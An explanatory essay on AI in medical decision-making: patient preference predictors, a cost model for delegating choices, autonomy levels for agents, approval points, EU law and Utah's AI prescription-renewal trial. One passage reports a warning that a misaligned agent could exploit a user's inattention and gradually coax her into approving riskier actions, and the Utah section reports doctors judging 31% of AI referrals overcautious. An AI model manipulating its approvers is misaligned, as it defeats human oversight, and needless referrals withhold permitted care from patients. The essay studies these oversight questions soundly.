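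In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined *patient preference predictor*, which would use a large survey to link treatment choices to characteristics such as age, sex, education and religion. For S, it might show that most young women of her background would refuse tube feeding. Critics objected that this is a fact about other women. In their view, respecting S means deciding for reasons she would recognise as her own, and she might not regard her age and sex as reasons.

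Earp and colleagues proposed the *personalised patient preference predictor* (P4) to meet this objection. It would be a language model trained on material by or about one person, such as emails, blog posts, health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. While she had capacity, she could also answer questions about imaginary treatments, or play games that made her trade one value against another. She could exclude material that no longer represented her, such as posts from ten years earlier. After she lost capacity, relatives could add what they knew about her.

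Developers would start with a model already trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of general text. They would then *fine-tune* it, or train it further on the person's own material, so that its predictions shift towards what she would write. They could give her medical questionnaire more influence than her shopping history by repeating it more often during training.

A doctor could then ask the model whether S would want tube feeding to continue. Earp and colleagues want it to predict which treatment she would prefer, how she would want others to make the decision (for example, how far to involve her parents), and how strong and certain these preferences are. Where the law gives relatives authority, they would decide what part the prediction should play.

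### What researchers have built and tested

By April 2026, nobody had reported a complete P4. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports work on a prototype that was unfinished and had not been formally tested. In *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* (Belanger, 2025), experts said that no hospital had yet deployed an AI surrogate.

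*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a P4. The predictor used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used only demographic data, another used information that health records would probably contain, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three, even the one limited to demographic data, predicted more accurately than the participants' partners. But the best accuracy, 70.6%, is only slightly higher than the 68% for surrogates in the systematic review, and the predictor covers a single decision.

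In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, now an old language model. They showed it how a patient had chosen between pairs of cancer treatments that differed in survival, health side effects and cost, then asked it to predict the patient's other choices. After 28 examples, it was right about 70% of the time. In a separate test, its accuracy was 53% after five examples, little better than guessing, and 64% after ten. However, the 50 patients were synthetic. The researchers had generated them from real patients' answers, and real people may choose less consistently.

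The most impressive figure comes from a study outside medicine, in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and had language models answer survey questions as each person would. Earp and colleagues give the result as about 85% and say that this would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later, whereas the surrogates' 68% is simply how often their answers matched the patients'. If people repeated 80% of their answers, a model that did 85% as well would also match them 68% of the time.

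None of these studies shows that a prediction matched what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. Earp and colleagues suggest following people who are close to losing capacity and comparing predictions with what they say shortly before they lose it and, if they recover, afterwards. That would be a better test, though a serious illness can change what a person wants.

### Is a P4 either unnecessary or unhelpful?

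Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that better engineering won't make P4s worthwhile. If a patient's records contain evidence of what she would want, her family and doctors should look at that evidence themselves, and if the records contain no such evidence, the model has nothing personal to base a prediction on.

She imagines a woman who, after a car crash, can survive only on life support, brain-damaged and completely paralysed. A month earlier, the woman had told a close friend, in a long and serious exchange of messages, that she could think of nothing worse than living like that. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more from reading the messages, because they could see when she said it, to whom, and how seriously. Fine-tuning discards most of this context.

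If she had never written anything relevant, the model would still answer, based on patterns in its general training text. Her family might mistake this population-based prediction for her own view, especially if it was written in her style.

Marchegiani thinks conflicting evidence is the most realistic case. The woman might have spent most of her life in a church that considered withdrawing life support a sin, and often repeated this to her family, but then recently confided to a friend that she had doubts. A model trained on all her messages would tend to reproduce the view she had expressed most often, even if she was giving it up.

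As an alternative, Marchegiani proposes a *patient preference retriever*, which would search the patient's records for relevant statements and show them word for word, with their date, source and context. It would sort them into evidence for and against the treatment, and the family and doctors would interpret them. This would expose far more of the patient's private life than a prediction would. The woman hid her doubts from her family because she feared their judgement, and the retriever could show them the messages in which she expressed those doubts. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality might look at the results first.

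A retriever can't avoid interpretation altogether. Marchegiani's sample output lists an organ donor registration as evidence that the patient might not want life-sustaining treatment, and an email about the importance of her faith as evidence that she might. Both inferences are debatable, but relatives can see the email and disagree, whereas nobody can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer back to the messages behind it.

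Her dilemma also leaves out the person who never discussed life support but left hundreds of small clues in how they talked about independence, pain, risk and their grandmother's last years. No single message would settle whether they would want it, but together the messages might make one answer much more likely. Earp and colleagues hoped in 2024 that a P4 would detect this kind of underlying structure. Marchegiani would probably reply that weak clues don't express a view about treatment, but surrogates rely on them all the time.

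In their 2026 defence, published a month before Marchegiani's paper, Earp and colleagues answer similar criticisms from others. They treat the risk that a model will fall back on its general training as a technical problem, since developers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning affects the model. They also think critics should compare a P4 with current surrogates, who are often wrong, rather than with certainty. They want experiments to settle both points.

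They add that a P4 could give reasons, for example by citing an old email in which a man said he would never want to live unable to communicate. Here they concede a good deal to Marchegiani, because a family that has the email hardly needs the prediction. A P4 would be most useful when the evidence consists of many faint clues, but its prediction would then also be hardest for the family to check, and they would have to rely on a track record that the P4 doesn't have yet.

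### Getting what one would have chosen

If a P4 were always right, S would receive the treatment that fitted her values, whatever her husband or parents preferred. If autonomy means that a person's own values govern her life, accurate prediction supports autonomy, probably better than surrogates do. But S would not have decided anything, and the bioethicist Marco Annoni, whom Marchegiani quotes, holds that respecting a patient's autonomy requires her to have expressed the preference "through some specific act of self-determination".

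Even a perfect prediction of how someone would vote doesn't entitle anyone to vote for her, because the vote is hers to cast. But officials can leave a vote uncast, whereas S's doctors must either continue the feeding or stop it. Being faithful to S's values is therefore a good reason to choose one option over the other, even if it can't replace a choice she never made. Earp and colleagues largely accept this. Funer and Hempeler report that Earp's group now describes respect for autonomy as a spectrum and ranks explicit instructions above predictions.

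Their 2026 paper moves the P4 still further from choice, because they favour predicting what fits a patient's deeper values over predicting what she *would* choose. If she had always refused injections because she was so afraid of needles, they would not withhold an intravenous drug for that reason once she lost capacity. This is sensible if the aim is to serve her values, but while she had capacity, doctors had to accept her refusal even though it came from fear. One of the 400 German doctors whom Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) surveyed for *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* likewise wrote that irrational decisions are sometimes legitimate.

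### Informing a surrogate, consenting in advance, authorising the machine

A prediction can inform a surrogate's decision. S's husband and parents could consult a P4 even though she had never heard of one, if the law let them use her data. They would still decide, and S would have delegated nothing. The main danger is that they might treat the answer as settling their dispute because it is worded confidently. When Benzinger and colleagues asked the doctors about risks, 146 mentioned dehumanised decisions and 55 mentioned excessive reliance on the software, especially by inexperienced colleagues.

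Alternatively, a person could consent in advance to the use of a predictor, choosing which of her data to include and how much weight the prediction should have against her relatives' opinions. A human surrogate would still make the final decision. This respects her preferences about how others decide for her, which even an accurate prediction might ignore. Many people seem open to using a predictor. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 78.9% of 1,169 people would want one used if a car accident left them incapacitated.

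Relatives may not feel bound by a patient's advance consent to let a machine decide. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for others. Of these, 21 supported the idea of such predictors, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how to make the decisions, whatever the patient would have preferred. If surrogates act on that view, the patient's consent could have little effect in practice. Rid and Wendler suggested treating a prediction as a "weak default", which doctors follow unless the surrogate objects, or a "strong default", which they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. A patient who wanted her choice to bind her relatives would need something close to a strong default.

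Shalowitz and colleagues suggested in 2007 that people might state in an advance directive whether they wanted a chosen surrogate or a population-based predictor to make their decisions. Someone might prefer the predictor because she wants to spare her children the guilt, or because she expects them to quarrel. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning how often surrogates don't know what patients want.

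The case for allowing this is strongest for people who have nobody to appoint. Suppose a widower without children or close friends learns that he has early dementia while he still has capacity. He has read what the predictor does and how often it is wrong, and he would rather rely on it than on a doctor he has never met. His authorisation is an act of self-determination, but it settles only who decides. If he later loses capacity and develops pneumonia, the machine chooses whether he receives antibiotics, and he makes no choice about them. The same would be true if he had appointed a brother.

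A brother, however, would remain the same person in the ways that matter for the appointment, while a company might replace its model every few months. Critics of the P4 also point out that slightly rewording a question can change a language model's answer. To know what he was authorising, the widower would have to specify the version of the model, the data, the decisions it may make and perhaps the exact questions. The law would also have to recognise the arrangement. Shalowitz and colleagues note that American states have their own rules about who decides for incapacitated patients, and that replacing surrogates may require changing those rules.

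### Who could revoke the machine's authority?

The widower can cancel the arrangement while he has capacity, and perhaps later during a lucid spell. But it takes effect only when he lacks capacity, so he will usually be unable to end it while it operates. Davies and Parker's patient, by contrast, could dismiss his appointed doctor at any stage.

Whether or not he signs, the widower will lose the ability to decide, and someone will then have to decide for him. The authorisation therefore takes away little freedom that he would otherwise have kept. This makes him unlike the man who sells himself into slavery, who could have gone on running his own life if he had not signed. A power to revoke the authorisation matters mainly because the machine may be wrong or the widower may have changed.

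Suppose a man's old emails are full of contempt for life in a care home, and the machine predicts that he would refuse antibiotics. He now lives in one, enjoys his meals and laughs with the nurses. A doctor in Benzinger and colleagues' study warned that healthy people often can't imagine living with a disability, whereas many disabled people report a good quality of life and want full treatment. Earp and colleagues agree that a patient's present attitudes deserve attention. But being content doesn't revoke a legal document, so his contentment will count only if someone else notices it and has the power to act.

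Relatives are the obvious people to hold the power to overrule the machine, but if any relative can use it for any reason, the machine's decisions are little more than advice. If a woman chose the machine to keep her quarrelling children out of the decision, they could still fight over it. The hospital could hold the power instead, but it has its own interests. Some of the surrogates in the interviews feared that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, and a hospital could do this by overruling only the predictions that favour such care. A court would be more independent but often too slow for a decision about pneumonia.

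The most promising solution is for the person to name, in the document, someone who can suspend the machine's authority on stated grounds: evidence that a prediction contradicts the person's values, a change to the model, or signs that the person now wants something else. For the widower, this might have to be an independent advocate, who would need to recognise when something had gone wrong but not to know what he would have chosen. Wilkinson and colleagues, discussing a related tool that would simulate how a person's values might change, say that imperfect predictions may still be valuable if nobody treats them as authoritative. An authorisation that nobody could suspend would treat them as authoritative.

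He also has a simpler option while he still has capacity. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by the bioethicists Ballantyne and Style that a P4 could draft a person's advance directive for him to correct and approve. If the draft said that the widower would refuse antibiotics once he no longer recognised anyone, he could strike that out. If he read the draft carefully, the directive he signed would be his own decision, and he could change it for as long as he had capacity. No directive covers everything, so doctors might still need a prediction one day, but by then his corrections would show how often the model had been wrong about him.

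## How can decisions be divided between people and machines?

When the widower corrects a draft directive, he shares the work with the machine, which proposes the wording while he decides what to sign. Other decisions can go almost entirely to the person or to the machine. Which division makes sense depends on several competing factors, and a simple model of one person's choice helps to separate them.

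### A model with invented numbers

Someone who decides for herself may choose badly, and she has the work or dread of deciding. If she delegates to an AI system, it may choose badly, she has to keep an eye on it, and she gives up whatever deciding for herself was worth to her. She does better to delegate when the costs of deciding are greater than the costs of delegating:

e_h·L + c > e_a·(1 − r)·L + s + v

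- **L** is the loss from a wrong choice.
- **e_h** and **e_a** are the error rates of the person (h for human) and the AI, judged by the person's own values.
- **r** is the chance of reversing an AI error in time.
- **c** is the burden of deciding.
- **s** is the cost of supervising the AI.
- **v** is the worth of deciding for oneself.

The numbers below are invented for illustration and don't estimate anything. All the costs are in the same arbitrary units.

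| | Repeat prescription | Cancer treatment | Cancer treatment, lower v |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| e_h | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| e_a | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| r | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| s | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| v | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| **Cost of deciding** | **9** | **220** | **220** |
| **Cost of delegating** | **3.5** | **255** | **165** |

In the prescription case, a woman has taken the same blood pressure tablets for years and must decide whether to keep taking them. If she decides herself, her errors cause an average loss of 5, and the effort of deciding adds 4. If she delegates, the AI makes fewer errors and a pharmacist catches half of them, which leaves an average loss of 1.5. Supervising the AI and giving up a decision she values slightly add 2. She should delegate because the total loss is 3.5, compared with 9 if she decides herself.

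The man with bladder cancer faces an irreversible choice. The AI is somewhat more accurate than he is, but deciding matters so much to him that he should make the decision himself. A second man with the same disease and error rates, who places a value (v) of only 10 on deciding, should delegate. The two options are equally good when v is 65. If dread raised the first man's burden of deciding from 20 to 60, he should delegate too, because his loss from deciding would be 260, slightly more than the 255 from delegating.

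Judging errors by the person's own values can change whether they should delegate. A system that ranks treatments only by survival, as Watson did, might have an error rate of 0.3 by the second man's values. His loss from delegating would then be 315, so he should decide for himself after all. Patients will rarely know a system's error rate by their own values.

The formula is also slightly unfair to people, because it allows for reversing the AI's errors but not their own. If someone also caught half of the woman's errors, the total for deciding herself would fall from 9 to 6.5, which is still more than 3.5. The asymmetry makes no difference for the cancer treatment, because r is zero.

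### Lost skill and the next decision

The evidence on whether delegation weakens skill is mixed, but where it does, the person's error rate, e_h, rises and further delegation looks better. Suppose a woman manages her own savings. A wrong choice costs 100, her error rate is 0.05 and the burden of deciding is 1, so deciding costs her 6. Delegating to an AI system with an error rate of 0.06, no chance of reversal, a supervision cost of 1 and a v of 2 would cost her 9, so she should keep the decision.

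Her bank then switches her to automated management, and she leaves it on for five years. By the end, her error rate has doubled to 0.10, and deciding for herself would cost 11. Under the formula, delegating is now the better choice, although the AI has not improved. She is also worse off, because her best option now costs 9 instead of 6. If she repeated the calculation every year, she would find nothing wrong with the latest one.

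To avoid this trap, she would have to count the skill she expects to lose as a disadvantage of delegating before she starts. An organisation should do the same so that it doesn't end up like the hospital with no pathologists left.

### Is the right to decide a cost?

Putting a number on v invites a serious objection. Suppose the AI's error rate for the cancer treatment fell to 0.05. Even for the first man, delegating would then carry a loss of only 155, against 220 for deciding himself. If v is just one loss among several, his hospital could use these figures to justify taking the decision away from him for his own good. Yet a capable Jehovah's Witness may refuse a transfusion however large the expected benefit. Her right to decide is a constraint on what others may do to her, even when violating it would produce a better result.

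A defender of the model can reply that only the patient who holds the right may apply the formula. The patient sets v, c and L by her own values and may ignore the answer. This fits meta-autonomy, since she still decides whether to delegate. On this view, the constraint determines who may do the calculation, and the calculation helps that person decide what to do.

That reply seems right for most decisions, though some people will think that certain choices, such as whom to marry, don't belong in a calculation at all. Setting v to infinity could represent this view, but that only restates that the formula doesn't apply.

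The model fails in a different way when the person who delegates doesn't bear the loss. A doctor who lets an AI system choose her patient's treatment saves herself the burden of deciding, but the patient suffers if the choice is wrong. She might delegate far too much even if she perfectly weighed what was at stake for herself. This is a good reason to have rules about delegation as well as advice for individuals.

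### Five levels of autonomy for AI agents

Developers can use the same AI model to divide authority between people and machines in many ways. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish five levels by the user's role. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without a user's involvement, which is unrelated to governing one's life by one's own values. The woman whose train home is cancelled could have an agent at any of the five levels.

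| Level | User's role | The cancelled train |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She plans the journey and asks the agent to look up particular trains. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They draft a plan together and share the searching. She can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks whether she would rather pay more or arrive late. She can pause it and request changes. |
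| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the 18:40 and consults her only when it is stuck or about to pay. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books a ticket. She can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

Only the first two levels guarantee that the user can take over the work, as the pilot can in Floridi and colleagues' example. At level 3, the user may not be able to take over directly. At level 5, she can stop the agent but not correct it, and stopping it may leave her with half a journey booked. An off-switch satisfies the demand for an override only where it is safe for nobody to be in control.

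Feng and colleagues argue that developers should choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately, since a very capable agent can still ask before every step. They also separate autonomy from what an agent has the means to do, so the level alone is a poor measure of risk. A program that runs calculations all day without supervision is highly autonomous but can do little damage if it can use only a calculator.

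Such scales are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to rate the risks of agents, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. The five levels don't specify who must explain the AI's part to a patient or who is liable for mistakes. In *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, Zhang (2026) proposes four levels of medical AI that would link how much the system decides to what the doctor must tell the patient and how the law allocates liability. The AI itself would never be legally responsible.

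Feng and colleagues also suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the model, the tools or the setting in which the agent works. This would help someone like the widower, whose chosen system might change several times before he needed it. However, the level could be difficult to test. In the proposed test, people step in only if the agent fails, and an agent that completes its tasks without help counts as level 5. An agent that normally asks for advice but can carry on without an answer might then receive the same rating as one that never asks.

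### Written limits

A single level of autonomy for a whole agent is too crude for most people's purposes. The woman may be happy for an agent to search timetables unsupervised but want a say in how much it spends. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose that developers specify for each action whether an agent may do it alone, may only propose it, or may never do it. They worry that teams leave these choices in prompts and software settings, where nobody reviews them.

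The main example is a group of agents that prepare hospital patients to go home. The agents may read a patient's chart and compare lists of medicines without asking anyone. They may draft discharge instructions, which a clinician must approve. They may never sign a discharge order, send instructions to the patient, or change a standing order for medication, even if someone tells them to. If two agents reach conflicting conclusions, a clinician must resolve the conflict. The document also specifies when the system must stop, for example when data have been missing from the chart for two hours.

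Before writing any of this, the developers have to show that they need an agent. For the hospital system, they might commit in advance to cutting discharge delays by at least 20% over 90 patients. Arora and colleagues would reject an agent if its actions were irreversible or high-stakes. Sending a sick person home is high-stakes, so their example meets this standard only because the agents never complete the discharge themselves.

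The proposal is sensible but untested. Arora and colleagues developed it with two experienced practitioners and illustrated it with worked examples. The limits it sets divide authority between software and clinicians but barely address the patient. The document also needs to specify who will ask the patient what she wants, since she may prefer to stay another night until her daughter can collect her.

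Written limits matter even more for an agent that decides when to act. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper, considers assistants that monitor a person's messages, work and health all day and act without a new request. It argues that such an assistant needs a standing mandate, meaning an authorisation that the person can revoke. Revoking the mandate is different from shutting the system down, because a company may control the off switch while its customer controls the mandate. A patient could therefore stop an assistant from acting for her even if she could not turn it off.

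### Where to put an approval point

An approval point is a moment when an agent must stop until a person agrees. It is most useful just before an action with a large L and a small r, such as sending an email or paying for a ticket. Its value also depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent errs in 3% of its actions and each error costs 100. A reviewer who catches half the errors saves 1.5 per action, so the review is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If she grows tired and catches only one error in ten, it saves 0.3. The reviews may then cost more than they save, and the organisation may still believe it has a safeguard.

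Feng and colleagues see this kind of rubber-stamping as an open problem for level 4 agents. They also warn that an agent whose aims differ from its user's could take advantage of her inattention and gradually persuade her to approve riskier actions. An agent may also fail to recognise that an action is consequential, and so never ask for approval. Both problems are reasons for people to draw up in advance a short list of actions that always need approval, rather than leave the agent to judge when to ask.

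Approval also comes late in a decision. In Feng and colleagues' example, a level 4 agent picks a format for a report and asks the user to confirm it, whereas a level 3 agent asks what she needs from it. This difference could matter a great deal in medicine. If an AI system asks the man with bladder cancer to approve a bag, he can say no, but he may never think about the replacement bladder. Asking about his work and daily life would give him more control than letting him veto a recommendation, even though a level 3 agent still leads.

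### What European law and the World Health Organization require

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Corfmat, Martineau and Régis (2025), in *High-reward, high-risk technologies?*, summarise this as a ban on fully automated decisions that harm the individual. However, the test in Article 22 is whether the effect is significant, so it can also cover decisions that benefit the individual.

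There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. Medical decisions usually rely on health data, which has tighter rules. An organisation then needs safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent will often be the only practical option for a private company that offers automated treatment decisions.

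Even with the person's consent, the organisation must let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Corfmat and colleagues point out that human review can be difficult in practice, because the reviewer may not understand the system's reasoning either. The reviewer could still examine the patient and reach an independent decision, which would often be more useful than checking the system's reasoning.

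The word "solely" excludes most current medical AI, since a doctor normally makes the final decision. But a doctor who approves every AI recommendation adds very little to the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A patient might argue by analogy that an AI's treatment ranking is itself an automated decision if her doctor always follows it. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument.

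Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system safely. The amount of oversight should match the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so a well-monitored agent at level 4 might comply.

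These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, which include deciding how urgently emergency patients need care, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws regulate. The 2024 Act placed many medical devices in this second group.

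The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, holds that people should remain in control of health care systems and medical decisions. The guidance is advice to governments and has no legal force. It does not specify how closely a person must be involved. A strict reading would forbid an AI system from renewing a prescription on its own. On a looser reading, people remain in control if they choose which decisions to automate, monitor the results and can reverse the decisions.

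### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

Utah is testing something close to the first case in the model. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) explains that a 2024 state law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive particular rules so that companies can try out AI under supervision. The office has used this power to let Doctronic, a health technology company, renew prescriptions with AI. Utah can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

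The trial began around the start of 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes how it works. A patient confirms that she is in Utah and answers clinical questions, the system checks her prescription history, and she pays $4. At launch, the system covered about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

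In the first phase, a doctor checks each renewal that the AI recommends before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the AI may send renewals straight to the pharmacist, who can refer any of them to a doctor. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic could originally enter the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. The office now requires 250 within each group of medicines, and it still has to approve the move.

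TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results the office has published for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

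Out of every 100 requests, then, the AI recommended six or seven renewals that a doctor wasn't ready to approve, and referred about nine that it could have handled. In the second phase, those six or seven would have gone directly to a pharmacist. They weren't necessarily dangerous, since a doctor may ask for a blood test that turns out to be normal. But 91% is lower than the figure Doctronic gave regulators before the launch, when it said its system matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, though that was a different task.

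The results have clear limits. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, though the state has started an independent review. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report about three months into the trial, the Utah office said it had heard of no serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone trying to misuse the system might exploit.

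In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the trial. The board had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor reassesses the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs. This challenges the idea that a repeat prescription is routine and has a small L. The board is surely right about some drugs, since wrongly renewing a heart-rhythm drug can do far more harm than wrongly renewing a skin cream. The office has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache medicines.

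The state refused to suspend the trial because doctors were still checking every recommendation. That answers the objection to the first phase but not the objection to the second. Every prescription will continue to carry a licensed doctor's name, even when the AI has followed a general protocol and no doctor has looked at the case. This gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible. It also puts the doctor in much the same position as the one who had 48 seconds for each letter, although she does not review the case at all.

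The legal scholar Michelle Mello discusses the trial in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if errors injure patients, and warned that companies may later make large changes to a system without the scrutiny it received at the start. The contract preserves patients' existing legal remedies, but that doesn't settle what standard of care a court should apply to software, so her complaint still has some merit.

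Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026, and the office says that any continuation requires a decision. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), from early November, reports that the state kept the programme despite the board's protest. On 5 October, Utah announced three more trials. In one, an app made by Nolla Health chooses a patient's first acne treatment from eight creams and gels. In the others, August AI will handle refills and Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems.

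Doctors will review the Nolla app's prescriptions before they go out for the first 100 patients and weekly, after they go out, for the next 400. After that, doctors will check at least 10% each month. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), to move to the next stage, doctors must agree with at least 95% of the prescriptions, and the app must never miss a case that it should have passed to a doctor. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the doctor starts as an approver and ends up close to an observer. Reviewing prescriptions a week later is reasonable for a cream that might cause redness, but it would be too late for a drug that can harm a patient within a day.

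The office's stated rule matches the model: the greater the harm from a wrong answer, and the harder it is to undo, the less willing the office is to test AI. The rule leaves out how much the patient herself values the decision, but she can express that by going to a doctor instead.

### Which protections can a patient waive?

A patient who uses Doctronic comes much closer to delegating willingly than one whose hospital uses AI to read her slides. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) requires the company to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain, and patients must acknowledge this before they continue. Its disclosure section doesn't require the company to tell them how often the system is wrong, though it is hard to compare the system with a doctor without knowing that.

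A patient may give up protections that are optional for her to use. In Utah, she can decline to see a doctor for a routine renewal, and she can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, but she never has to. Under the GDPR, she can explicitly consent to a fully automated decision and choose not to challenge it. As in ordinary medicine, she may also decline to hear the details, but consent under the GDPR must be informed, so she can't refuse all explanation and still give it.

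A patient can't release others from their duties. A European company that relies on her consent must keep human intervention available and let her withdraw that consent at any time. Once the AI Act's oversight duties apply, a developer won't be able to avoid them by getting patients to sign a form. In Utah, patients can't opt out of the doctor's check in the first phase or get the AI to renew a controlled drug. The state also bars the companies from broadly disclaiming liability in their terms of use.

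Someone who thinks adults should be free to delegate as they like might find it paternalistic to require a doctor in reserve for the widower if he prefers a machine to a doctor he has never met. The usual answer is that if patients could waive this protection, a company could make the waiver a condition of its service, and then everyone would sign. The requirement protects people who want a human and barely burdens him, since he can ignore it. The compulsory check in Utah's first phase imposes more on him, because a doctor examines his case whether he likes it or not. That check is easier to defend as a temporary measure while the state finds out how often the AI is wrong.

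Consenting to an automated decision is also different from consenting to treatment. If the man with bladder cancer agreed under the GDPR that software could choose between the two operations, he would have permitted this use of his data. The surgeon would still need his informed consent before she removed his bladder, and he could refuse.
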